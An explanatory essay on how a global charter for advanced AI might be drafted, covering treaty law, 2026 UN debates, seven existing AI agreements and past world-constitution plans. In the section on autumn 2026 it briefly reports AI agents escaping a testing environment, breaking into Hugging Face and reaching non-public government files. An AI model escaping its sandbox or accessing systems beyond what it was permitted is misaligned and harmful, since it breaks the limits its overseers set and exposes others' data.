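# Drafting a global charter for advanced AI without imposing one civilisation's values

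## What a charter for advanced AI is and why governments are asking for one

A charter for advanced AI would be a founding text for the international control of the most capable AI systems. It would set out the purposes of that control, create institutions to carry it out and give them powers. States have not yet adopted one. In autumn 2026, ministers, UN officials and the heads of AI companies asked for international rules, but the documents they had in mind ranged from a shared set of testing methods to a binding treaty, and these are easy to confuse.

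"Frontier AI" is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change every few months. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. To train such a system, computers adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its output fits a vast body of text, images and code. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. The largest runs use more than 10²⁵ operations, which would take a machine doing a trillion operations a second about 300,000 years. Drafters favour this measure because a run of that size needs a building full of specialised chips, and because an inspector can estimate the figure before anyone knows what the finished model can do. It is only a rough guide to capability, since better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

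Some drafters target superintelligence instead, usually meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. But in September 2026 President Trump announced "superintelligence" as the US government's official term for AI in general, according to a Polish news report, RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. A ban on "superintelligence" meant for systems that nobody has yet built could therefore be read to cover products already on sale.

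### Four kinds of text

Calling a text a charter does not determine whether it is legally binding. The UN Charter of 1945 is a charter in the full sense, with purposes, organs and powers, and it binds its members because it is also a treaty. European and North American governments signed the Charter of Paris for a New Europe in 1990 without intending it to be legally binding.

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that binds them in international law. A declaration is a text that states endorse without becoming legally bound. The two usually use different verbs. Treaty articles tend to use the phrase "each Party shall". In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments wrote that "we resolve to support" a network of safety research, and they noted that their approaches to AI risk might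 differ with national circumstances. A government that later loses interest in the network may face some embarrassment, but it has broken no legal duty.

A framework convention is a treaty in which the parties first agree on principles and institutions and leave the detailed duties to later protocols, which each party may accept or refuse. The 1992 UN convention on climate change is the familiar model. The numerical emission targets for rich countries came five years later in the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States signed but did not ratify.

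### One treaty, from first draft to entry into force

Suppose sixty states set out to write a treaty on AI testing. Under its main article, each party must make developers on its territory submit any model trained with more than a stated amount of compute to independent testers before release. Each party must also report serious incidents to the others.

The rules for making such a treaty come mostly from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is founded on consent. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's agreement. Under Article 52, a treaty that one state extracts from another by unlawful force is void. The need for consent follows from sovereignty, a state's legal authority over its own territory and affairs, which includes the power to bind itself. So fifty-nine states cannot outvote the sixtieth and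 impose the testing duty on it. A treaty rule can still come to bind outsiders as custom, once states generally follow it and accept it as law, but that tends to take years, and a state that objects from the beginning can usually avoid being bound.

Delegates first negotiate the wording. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can then adopt the text, unless they choose a different rule. Many conferences work by consensus instead, which lets one determined delegation hold up the rest. Adoption settles the wording but does not legally bind any state.

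Ministers then sign the treaty. If it requires ratification, signing is a promise to consider joining. Signing has one legal effect under Article 18, which is that until a signatory makes clear that it will not join, it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A signatory of the testing treaty could hardly pass a law forbidding its companies to give outside testers access to their models, but it could still allow the release of untested models.

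A state agrees to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, normally after domestic approval. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must agree. Many treaties are signed but never ratified. The United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1970 and still has not ratified it.

A state might ratify the charter but add a statement that the article on testing will not apply to models its armed forces use. This is a reservation, a statement by which a joining state excludes or alters the effect of a provision for itself. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. The military exemption might meet this test, but an exemption for every model that the state's own companies train surely should not, because it would defeat the treaty's purpose.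 In most cases, each of the other parties judges for itself whether a reservation is compatible, and one that objects strongly enough can refuse to treat the treaty as in force between itself and the reserving state. Drafters who want to avoid such uneven obligations forbid reservations altogether and accept that fewer states may join.

The last step is entry into force, when the treaty becomes binding. The drafters decide what triggers it, and if they require thirty ratifications, the treaty will then bind only the thirty states that ratified. They could also require that the thirty include the states where the largest training runs take place. That would avoid a treaty that binds only states that host none of this training, but it would also let any one of the required states block the treaty by not ratifying it.

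A treaty can take many years to enter into force after states adopt it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which needed thirty-five ratifications, was adopted in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. On that timetable, a treaty adopted when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 would not bind any state until 2033.

### What people asked for in autumn 2026

The incidents behind the calls involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July, agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 23 September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government website in June and reached non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more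 powerful*.

The UN Security Council met on AI that same day, at France's invitation. The Council had first discussed the risks of AI in 2023, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, but this time the people building the systems came to ask for controls. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity.

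The requests were rather modest compared with that language. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest list. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report one, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do. He also wanted secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems for evaluation and for verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others keep it.

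Most of this needs no treaty. States can share incident reports and test methods under a declaration or an arrangement between their technical agencies. But a government would want a binding promise from its rivals before it accepted the weapons ban or any verification that lets foreigners examine a company's models.

Some governments went further than the companies. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the atom and said the international community must regulate it, according to People Matters' *Tech leaders to UN*. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported that the United Kingdom plans to seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The United States rejected any new global governance structure, China asked for closer cooperation and warned against "digital hegemony", and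 the meeting ended without an agreement.

In principle, the UN Security Council could bind states that have ratified no treaty on advanced AI, because UN members agreed in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. But any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a resolution.

Three days later Singapore raised the idea of a treaty. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, quotes Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan telling the General Assembly that states should "explore all options, including the idea of" a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, which is more tentative than the headline. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake. He wanted rules, and perhaps an institution that would do for AI some of what the International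 Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology and the International Telecommunication Union does for networks. President Erdoğan of Türkiye also asked for a common legal framework in his speech to the Assembly.

Balakrishnan compared the rules he had in mind to traffic lights, which people understand in the same way in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore. Drivers do not care which colour means stop as long as everyone agrees, and the same is true of a common format for incident reports. But people do care what a charter says about what AI is for and who may build it, so the comparison fits only part of a charter.

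The third request came at an AI safety summit that the UN and the government of Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November. António Guterres, in his last weeks as UN Secretary-General, asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he calls on states to "begin discussions". In Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, he goes further and calls on them to "develop within the next year" a framework with independent oversight, which means a deadline of late 2027.

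Under either wording, Guterres's framework would not bind any state. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. Before the summit, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation" (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). He described it as something countries could use to build up their own national safety systems. Singapore's framework convention, by contrast, would bind the states that ratified it, despite the similar name. In his opening speech, Guterres also said he was not proposing a single model for all countries, and WAM (2026) reported that he wanted comparable assessments and common terms so that national approaches could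 work together.

The summit's closing text was weaker still, a political appeal by the hosts with no firm funding. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to anything. Much of the appeal concerned capacity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urged more investment in the Global South, a loose name for developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A state without such a team could ratify a duty to report AI incidents but have nobody to detect them.

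### Whose text, and whose consent

A text that claims to speak for humanity can still reflect where its authors come from. Altman's speech to the Council illustrates this. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026) quotes him as saying that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to "impose their worldview on everyone else". Yet he also spoke of making AI "democratic", of benefits "by people and for people", which would remind an American of Lincoln, and of AI that empowers individuals to realise their potential. Together these phrases put the individual first, though few governments would object to any one of them and there is no reason to suspect bad faith.

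Others at these meetings had different priorities. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted equal weight for development and security. TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* paraphrases Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, as wanting countries to develop AI locally so that it reflects local priorities and values and protects national sovereignty. Each of the three would open the charter's preamble differently. Many governments have had no chance to suggest an opening. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion of AI.

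The other difficulty is consent, since states are in very unequal positions. Gill remarked that developers may build the models in "a couple of geographies" while the risk can travel anywhere. A country where nobody trains frontier models would give up almost nothing by ratifying the imaginary testing treaty and would gain some protection. The United States or China would have to let outsiders examine its leading companies' products, and perhaps hold back a technology in which each fears falling behind the other. Under the Vienna rule, if 190 states ratified the treaty but those two did not, the home governments of most frontier developers would have no duties under it.

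Small states have some power of their own. When Mottley was asked at Bridgetown whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it had to be a condition of the sale. Barbados can impose that condition without a treaty, because it can legislate on what companies sell in its territory. It is much less certain that a frontier developer would accept the condition rather than leave a market of fewer than 300,000 people.

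## What governments have agreed so far

Between November 2021 and November 2026, governments agreed seven international texts that anyone drafting a charter for advanced AI would have to start from. Two are treaties: a convention negotiated at the Council of Europe and the agreement founding a new AI organisation in Shanghai. The other five are not binding, but two of them deal with frontier AI more directly than either treaty appears to.

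### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for its human rights court. On 5 September 2024 it opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party promises to keep AI consistent with all three. It must protect privacy and equality, give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights, and manage risks throughout a system's life, with testing before first use "where appropriate". It must also assess whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, but it decides for itself. The convention usually requires a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state that already has suitable laws doesn't need to change them.

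The concessions are mostly in Article 3, on scope. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". This choice was a compromise with the United States, which took part in the negotiations as an observer and had wanted a text limited to public bodies. Private companies build nearly all frontier AI, so the convention's effect on frontier AI depends largely on the declaration in which each government states its choice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three of these declarations. Norway will apply the main chapters to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, which it had already passed.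 Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them.

A party need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security, as long as those activities respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption is awkward for frontier AI, because some of the worst incidents so far happened during testing. It probably would not have applied to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, since a break-in can expose personal data. But a government that disagreed would not have to answer to a court, because under Article 29 parties settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

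Each party also does its own checking, through an oversight body that must be independent and properly resourced. The party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. Foreign inspectors have no right to examine anything. The drafters were stricter about reservations, allowing only one, for federal states whose central government cannot legislate on everything. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

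Nine states and the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the first day, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* reports sixteen states and the EU as signatories after a year. By 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed twenty states and the EU, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. The convention was therefore not in force, and could not be until at least three months after four more signatories had ratified.

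The exemptions may have led the United States to sign, but more than two years later they had not led any state to ratify. The EU could ratify easily because it had already passed the law it will use to comply.

The main values the convention names are human rights, democracy, the rule of law, human dignity and individual autonomy. The preamble calls for a "globally applicable legal framework" and also refers to cooperation with states "that share the same values". The rule on joining follows the second phrase. A state that took no part in the negotiations, such as China, can join only if it is invited, and the existing parties must agree unanimously to the invitation.

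### The Shanghai agreement

China proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai, where 29 states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Beijing news site 千龙网 in *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). The total had reached 38 by November, according to the Russian business site Клерк.ру in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной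 организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), but the United States is not a member.

Governments that signed describe the organisation's work in similar terms. Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026) lists its main functions as aligning technical standards, making AI products work with one another and encouraging open-source development. According to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, Kazakhstan's government added the aim of closing the technology gap between countries and said the organisation would deal only with AI for civilian purposes. This treaty therefore also excludes military AI. None of these official summaries mentions a duty to test models, report incidents or limit training, or any means of checking on members.

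That would make the agreement a treaty in the full legal sense, though very little in it constrains AI. Joining the organisation is still a real commitment, because it can later adopt standards and programmes. For a country with no frontier developer, membership offers technology in return for little.

The date the agreement enters into force is unclear. The Russian government accepted it in November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. Клерк.ру gives 26 November 2026 as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree accepting it. A national decree and a multilateral treaty seldom take effect on the same day, so the date may apply only to the decree.

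According to the Chinese ministry's summary, the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter, is "people-centered", and upholds "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a phrase Chinese diplomats use about global governance in general. The summary also calls for AI to develop in a "healthy, orderly" way and in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It does not mention democracy or human rights, although the purposes of the UN Charter include respect for human rights.

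### The texts that almost everyone accepted

In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They included China but not the United States, which had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. The United States rejoined in 2023 and has announced that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

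The wording of the UNESCO recommendation is surprisingly strong for a text with so many supporters. Member states agreed that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that as a rule humans should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Their stated values include human rights and dignity, flourishing ecosystems, diversity, and "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". But the recommendation does not oblige states to follow it. UNESCO's constitution requires each member to put a recommendation before its own authorities within a year and report on what it has done, and a government can meet both duties while continuing a mass surveillance programme.

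Three years later, in September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote, as an annex to a wider declaration called the Pact for the Future. Russia tried to add a paragraph on keeping the UN out of states' domestic affairs, but the Assembly decided by 143 votes to 7 not to consider it. On AI, the members agreed to create a scientific panel and to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They left out military AI and any duty on developers. The compact is written in the language of the UN's development work, with much about closing digital divides and about an inclusive digital future that respects human rights.

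The Compact did at least produce institutions. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution setting up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with forty experts who serve in a personal capacity, and asked them for reports that are relevant to policy without prescribing it. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. The panel cannot require a company to hand over data or open a model to testing, but it can apply public pressure. In a first brief on 21 September 2026, it called for changes to AI safeguards because the current ones were "unravelling", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Guterres encouraged experts from the frontier companies to engage with the panel, which is voluntary, as Asianet Newsable reported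 in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

The New Delhi declaration closed the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States and China. The United States and the United Kingdom had declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit a year earlier, so the Indian hosts did well to bring them in. They did it with a text about access to AI, skills and economic growth that barely mentions the dangers of frontier systems. The signatories also took note of a "Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI", a voluntary framework for sharing resources that creates no institution with powers. Unusually, the guiding principle they endorsed comes from Sanskrit, *sarvajan hitaya, sarvajan sukhaya*, meaning the welfare and happiness of all.

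### The two texts on frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

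The signatories of the Call only "call for" action, so they have promised nothing themselves. They want testing to be "mandatory", but they ask companies to build it into their own protocols and do not commit to passing a law. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call sets no capability thresholds and creates no agency. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency's inspectors can enter nuclear sites because states accepted inspections in binding agreements, whereas "enable verification" could mean much less.

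Reports of the number of signatories differ. The Finnish president's page lists 22 names, including the president of the European Commission and both the president and prime minister of Finland, so it covers twenty states. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September. Either another country had joined overnight or someone had counted Finland twice. The list remains open and includes Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch.

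Critics thought the Call too timid. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He is right that a worldwide agreement would be slow, but his remedy relies on the two governments with the most power over the companies, and most states that signed the Call have no comparable power.

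Seven weeks later, on 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

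This text is also non-binding, but the signatories say "we commit" rather than "we call for", and some commitments are specific. Developers commit to disclose the capabilities and known risks of their models, and to build mechanisms for shutting down a model within their control, "including during training and internal use". That covers the period before release, which the Council of Europe convention mostly leaves out. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers a confidential channel. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, so that others can compare them.

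The commitments are worded more weakly on harder subjects. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which a company could read as permission to go on as before. They only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards from models whose weights anyone can download. Several signatories publish or host such models, which may explain the weaker wording. The signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether" an international mechanism for reporting incidents would help. They promise "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, but only those that national authorities set or recognise, so the promise requires nothing in a country whose authorities have not set or recognised any.

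### The texts side by side

| Text | Binding? | States, and date of count | United States | China | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | No | 193 (November 2021) | Out (not a member in 2021) | In | None; states report on themselves |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force | 20 and the EU signed; only the EU ratified (23 October 2026) | Signed, not ratified | Out | National oversight bodies; states report on themselves |
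| Global Digital Compact | No | All 193 UN members, without a vote (September 2024) | In, but voted against the panel's membership in 2026 | In | None |
| New Delhi declaration | No | 88, including international organisations (21 February 2026) | In | In | None |
| WAICO agreement | Yes, once in force | 29 (16 July 2026); 38 (November 2026) | Out | In | None in the official summaries |
| Call for Control | No | 20 and the European Commission (21 September 2026) | Out | Out | Asks UN members to explore an institution for it |
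| Paris Declaration | No | 9, with 9 companies (9 November 2026) | Out | Out | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |

The United States and China have both joined only two of the seven agreements, the Global Digital Compact and the New Delhi declaration. Neither is binding or provides for verification. Each country has signed one treaty that the other has not. None of the seven gives an international body the right to check what a government or company is doing.

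The three texts with the most supporters are all non-binding, and none would require much of a frontier developer. The Paris Declaration has the fewest signatory governments and the most specific commitments. Fifteen of the twenty states that signed the Call did not sign the Declaration, though some may not have had the chance.

Small groups have not produced strong duties either. The Call, the Paris Declaration and the Council of Europe convention all have few signatories. The first two have no legal force, and the convention has large exemptions and only one ratification. The UNESCO Recommendation has 193 supporters, yet its prohibitions are more absolute than anything in the Paris text. Governments seem willing to accept strong wording in large numbers when nobody can hold them to it, but they have avoided outside checks in groups of any size.

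Seven texts are also a small sample, and all come from the same five years. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, a complete ban and international inspectors, so a treaty can have both wide membership and strong terms, though no agreement on AI has yet combined them.

The texts differ more in the values they name than in the duties they set. The Council of Europe's text refers to democracy and individual autonomy, China's to shared benefits and orderly development, and India's to the welfare of all. The two frontier texts mostly avoid the question, and neither mentions "human rights" or "democracy". The Call relies on "human direction, oversight and control" and international law, and the Paris Declaration on safety, security, trust and responsibility. Few if any phrases in the Call would offend a government in Beijing or Washington, yet neither signed it. Removing contested values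 therefore does not seem enough to bring in the two states that matter most, although it may help with others.

Kazakhstan signed both the Call and the Shanghai agreement within ten weeks. Georgia signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Council of Europe convention, whose preambles are very different. Neither government seems to have thought it was choosing between civilisations. None of the three texts yet requires much of them, so signing more than one has placed little burden on them.

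## Choosing the scope: world constitution, single-purpose treaty or framework convention

A drafter who starts from these seven texts must first decide how much a charter should cover. A world constitution, the widest choice, would set up a government above the states with authority over AI as well as war, trade and much else. A single-purpose treaty would deal with one danger and create one agency to handle it. A framework convention, the form Singapore raised in September 2026, would postpone the detailed duties. A wider text usually takes more power from states, and its drafters have to answer more questions on which cultures disagree.

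### Three constitutions for the world

World federalists want a federal government over the nations, like the one over the American states. The atomic bomb brought their movement to its peak. On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, Robert Hutchins, chancellor of the University of Chicago, gave a radio talk calling for world institutions stronger than the new UN. The delegates who drafted the UN's charter had not known about the bomb. Several of his professors then brought Hutchins a plan. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, they argued that a university that had led research on atomic energy should also lead research on world institutions.

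The Committee to Frame a World Constitution worked from November 1945 to July 1947. A note in The Great Ideas' *The Making of World Government* (2023) lists thirteen members in October 1946, and eleven of them signed the resulting constitution. Richard McKeon, a philosopher who had helped start the project, refused to sign. Seven of the eleven were American by birth. The others were G. A. Borgese, a writer who had left Mussolini's Italy, the French-born critic Albert Guérard, the Prague-born historian Erich Kahler and the Canadian economist Harold Innis. None of the eleven came from Asia, Africa, Latin America or the Soviet Union.

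*Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) proposed one elected delegate for every million people, or about 2,400 at the time, who would meet for a month every three years. They would elect a president and a Council of 99, which would make the laws. Each of nine world regions would have nine seats on the Council, and the other eighteen would go to nominees of worldwide organisations. The United States and its associates would therefore have as many regional seats as China, Japan and Korea combined, with perhaps a quarter of the population. Each region would nominate 27 candidates, and delegates from the whole world would elect nine of them, so Indian delegates would help choose the American members.

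This government could tax, issue money, settle borders, supervise immigration laws, limit national weapons and take over transnational monopolies. Its laws would bind individuals directly. States would keep any powers the constitution did not transfer but could not leave, because the world republic was to be "indivisible and one".

The draft attracted a good deal of attention. Time reported that the aviator Charles Lindbergh, once a leading isolationist, telephoned Hutchins to ask what world government was, saying he might be for it, and that Hutchins told him to call back in two years. *Law, peace, and world order* (Rosenboim, 2025) describes how the committee asked Hans Kelsen, who had helped write Austria's constitution, for comments before publication. Kelsen rejected the draft's foundation in natural law, the idea that some law holds everywhere whether or not anyone has enacted it. No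 government took the draft up, and the committee dissolved in June 1951, according to SNAC's *Committee to Frame a World Constitution*. *A Constitution for the World* (Mann Borgese, Hooker and colleagues, 1965) reprinted the text with essays on its problems, again without official result.

Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor who had emigrated from Poland, proposed something narrower. Their *World Peace Through World Law* (1958) is a set of amendments to the UN Charter that would give the UN binding powers over war and disarmament and leave most other subjects to states. Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* explains the main steps. Over ten years, every country would disband its armed forces, until only a World Peace Force had weapons. The General Assembly would become an elected parliament, and an Executive Council whose members would have no veto would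 replace the Security Council. Courts could try individuals, including heads of government, for breaking the disarmament laws.

Clark and Sohn grouped countries by population and gave every country in a group the same number of seats. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *The General Assembly*, give the figures from the 1966 edition. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would each have 30 of the 568 seats. The twelve largest countries, with 2,186 million people, would have 240 seats in total, and the other 87, with 891 million, would have 311. Each seat would therefore represent about nine million people in the twelve largest countries and three million in the others.

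The plan would have given small countries a smaller share of the votes than the UN's rule of one vote per state, though it looks generous to them on its own. The twelve largest countries had 12 per cent of the votes in the General Assembly and would have had 42 per cent under the plan. Franck points out that many new African and Asian members had recently been colonies, where white minorities had used weighted voting to keep control. Governments with that experience distrusted a formula from two American lawyers, however fair the arithmetic.

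Baratta, a world federalist, credits the book with helping the campaign for complete disarmament, a goal the American and Soviet governments took up. In September 1961 their negotiators, John McCloy and Valerian Zorin, agreed a joint statement that included staged disarmament, inspection without a veto and a UN peace force. The statement was a list of principles for later talks, so Baratta is too generous in calling it a complete plan. The two sides still disagreed on whether inspectors could check the weapons each country kept during the process. The talks produced no treaty on complete disarmament.

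The third text is the Constitution for the Federation of Earth. Philip Isely, an American campaigner, led the drafting for the World Constitution and Parliament Association, and lawyers from India, Sri Lanka and Switzerland took part. UIA's *Preparing earth constitution* records four sessions of a "World Constituent Assembly" between 1968 and 1991.

In *Constitution for the Federation of Earth*, Martin, the association's president, describes a parliament with three houses. Voters in 1,000 districts of equal population, each with about eight million people today, would elect the House of Peoples. Each country would have one, two or three members in the House of Nations, depending on its population. University students and teachers would nominate candidates for a 200-member House of Counselors, and the other two houses would elect them. The world executive would have five heads, one from each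 continental division, and no army or veto. The world government would still have extensive powers over national affairs. The passages that Countercurrents (2018) reprinted allow it to supervise boundary settlements, hold plebiscites and decide which parts of existing international law to keep.

The association later held "provisional world parliaments" in 1982, 1985 and 1987, but no state has ratified the constitution. Even a sympathetic writer in The World Orders Forum (2024) thought it could come about only through the UN and its Charter's procedures, which would require the agreement of the governments it was meant to replace.

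### The case for a world government, and the fear of one

World federalists argued that a treaty is a promise between states, so when one state breaks it, the others can only complain, impose sanctions on a whole population or go to war, whereas a government can arrest the person responsible. Americans had tried both systems. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone, while the constitution written in 1787 let federal law apply directly to citizens. Drafters of an AI charter still have to answer the federalists' argument. Under a world constitution, a court could summon the head of a company that had carried out a forbidden training run, even if the company's government objected.

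In an exchange reprinted by The Great Ideas (2022), Rexford Tugwell, an economist on the Chicago committee, said that the UN was "simply periodic meetings among entirely sovereign nations" and that only a real government could keep the bomb from exploding. His colleague Mortimer Adler went further in the exchange. He thought a world government that controlled only nuclear weapons would fail, because states that kept their armies would also keep their diplomats and foreign policies, and the world would return to an arrangement like the UN.

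Borgese remarked in the same exchange that fear of the bomb, like the bomb itself, was an American monopoly. Americans already had the bomb and wanted security from it, while much of the world had more pressing worries, so a plan that offered only security would appeal mainly to Americans. The same division between security and development appeared at the Bridgetown summit in November 2026.

The main objection to world government, that it would become despotic, is older than the movement. Immanuel Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), preferred a league of free states to one state that absorbed the rest. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal state would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. John Rawls, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), agreed, and expected either global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil wars. The economist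 Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), worried more that a global tyranny would last. People under past tyrannies could flee abroad or at least compare their lives with those in neighbouring countries, and rival states could outlast or defeat the tyrants. None of this would be possible under a world government, because there would be no other countries.

The Chicago draft gives this objection some support. The president would also be chief justice, appoint the sixty judges of the highest tribunal, and chair the small Chamber of Guardians that controlled the armed forces. In an emergency, two-thirds of the Council and two-thirds of those judges could suspend freedom of speech for renewable periods of six months. As safeguards, the committee limited the president to one six-year term, let the Council block judicial appointments by a two-thirds vote, and created an elected Tribune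 of the People to defend minorities in court. However, no region could secede if these safeguards failed.

World federalists usually reply that they ask for limited powers, but those limits can change. Baratta counts it as a merit of the Clark–Sohn plan that it made amendment easier "so that its powers could grow", and a critic could rest the whole case against the plan on the same words. The Earth constitution reduces the danger by leaving out an army, but this leaves no obvious way to deal with an armed state that disobeys.

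An AI charter could raise the same fear without creating a world government. If only an international body could train the most capable systems, and those systems were as powerful as their makers expect, whoever controlled that body might be able to impose their will without an army. A body that could only inspect other people's systems, without building or running its own, would be far less dangerous.

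### Why the constitutions failed

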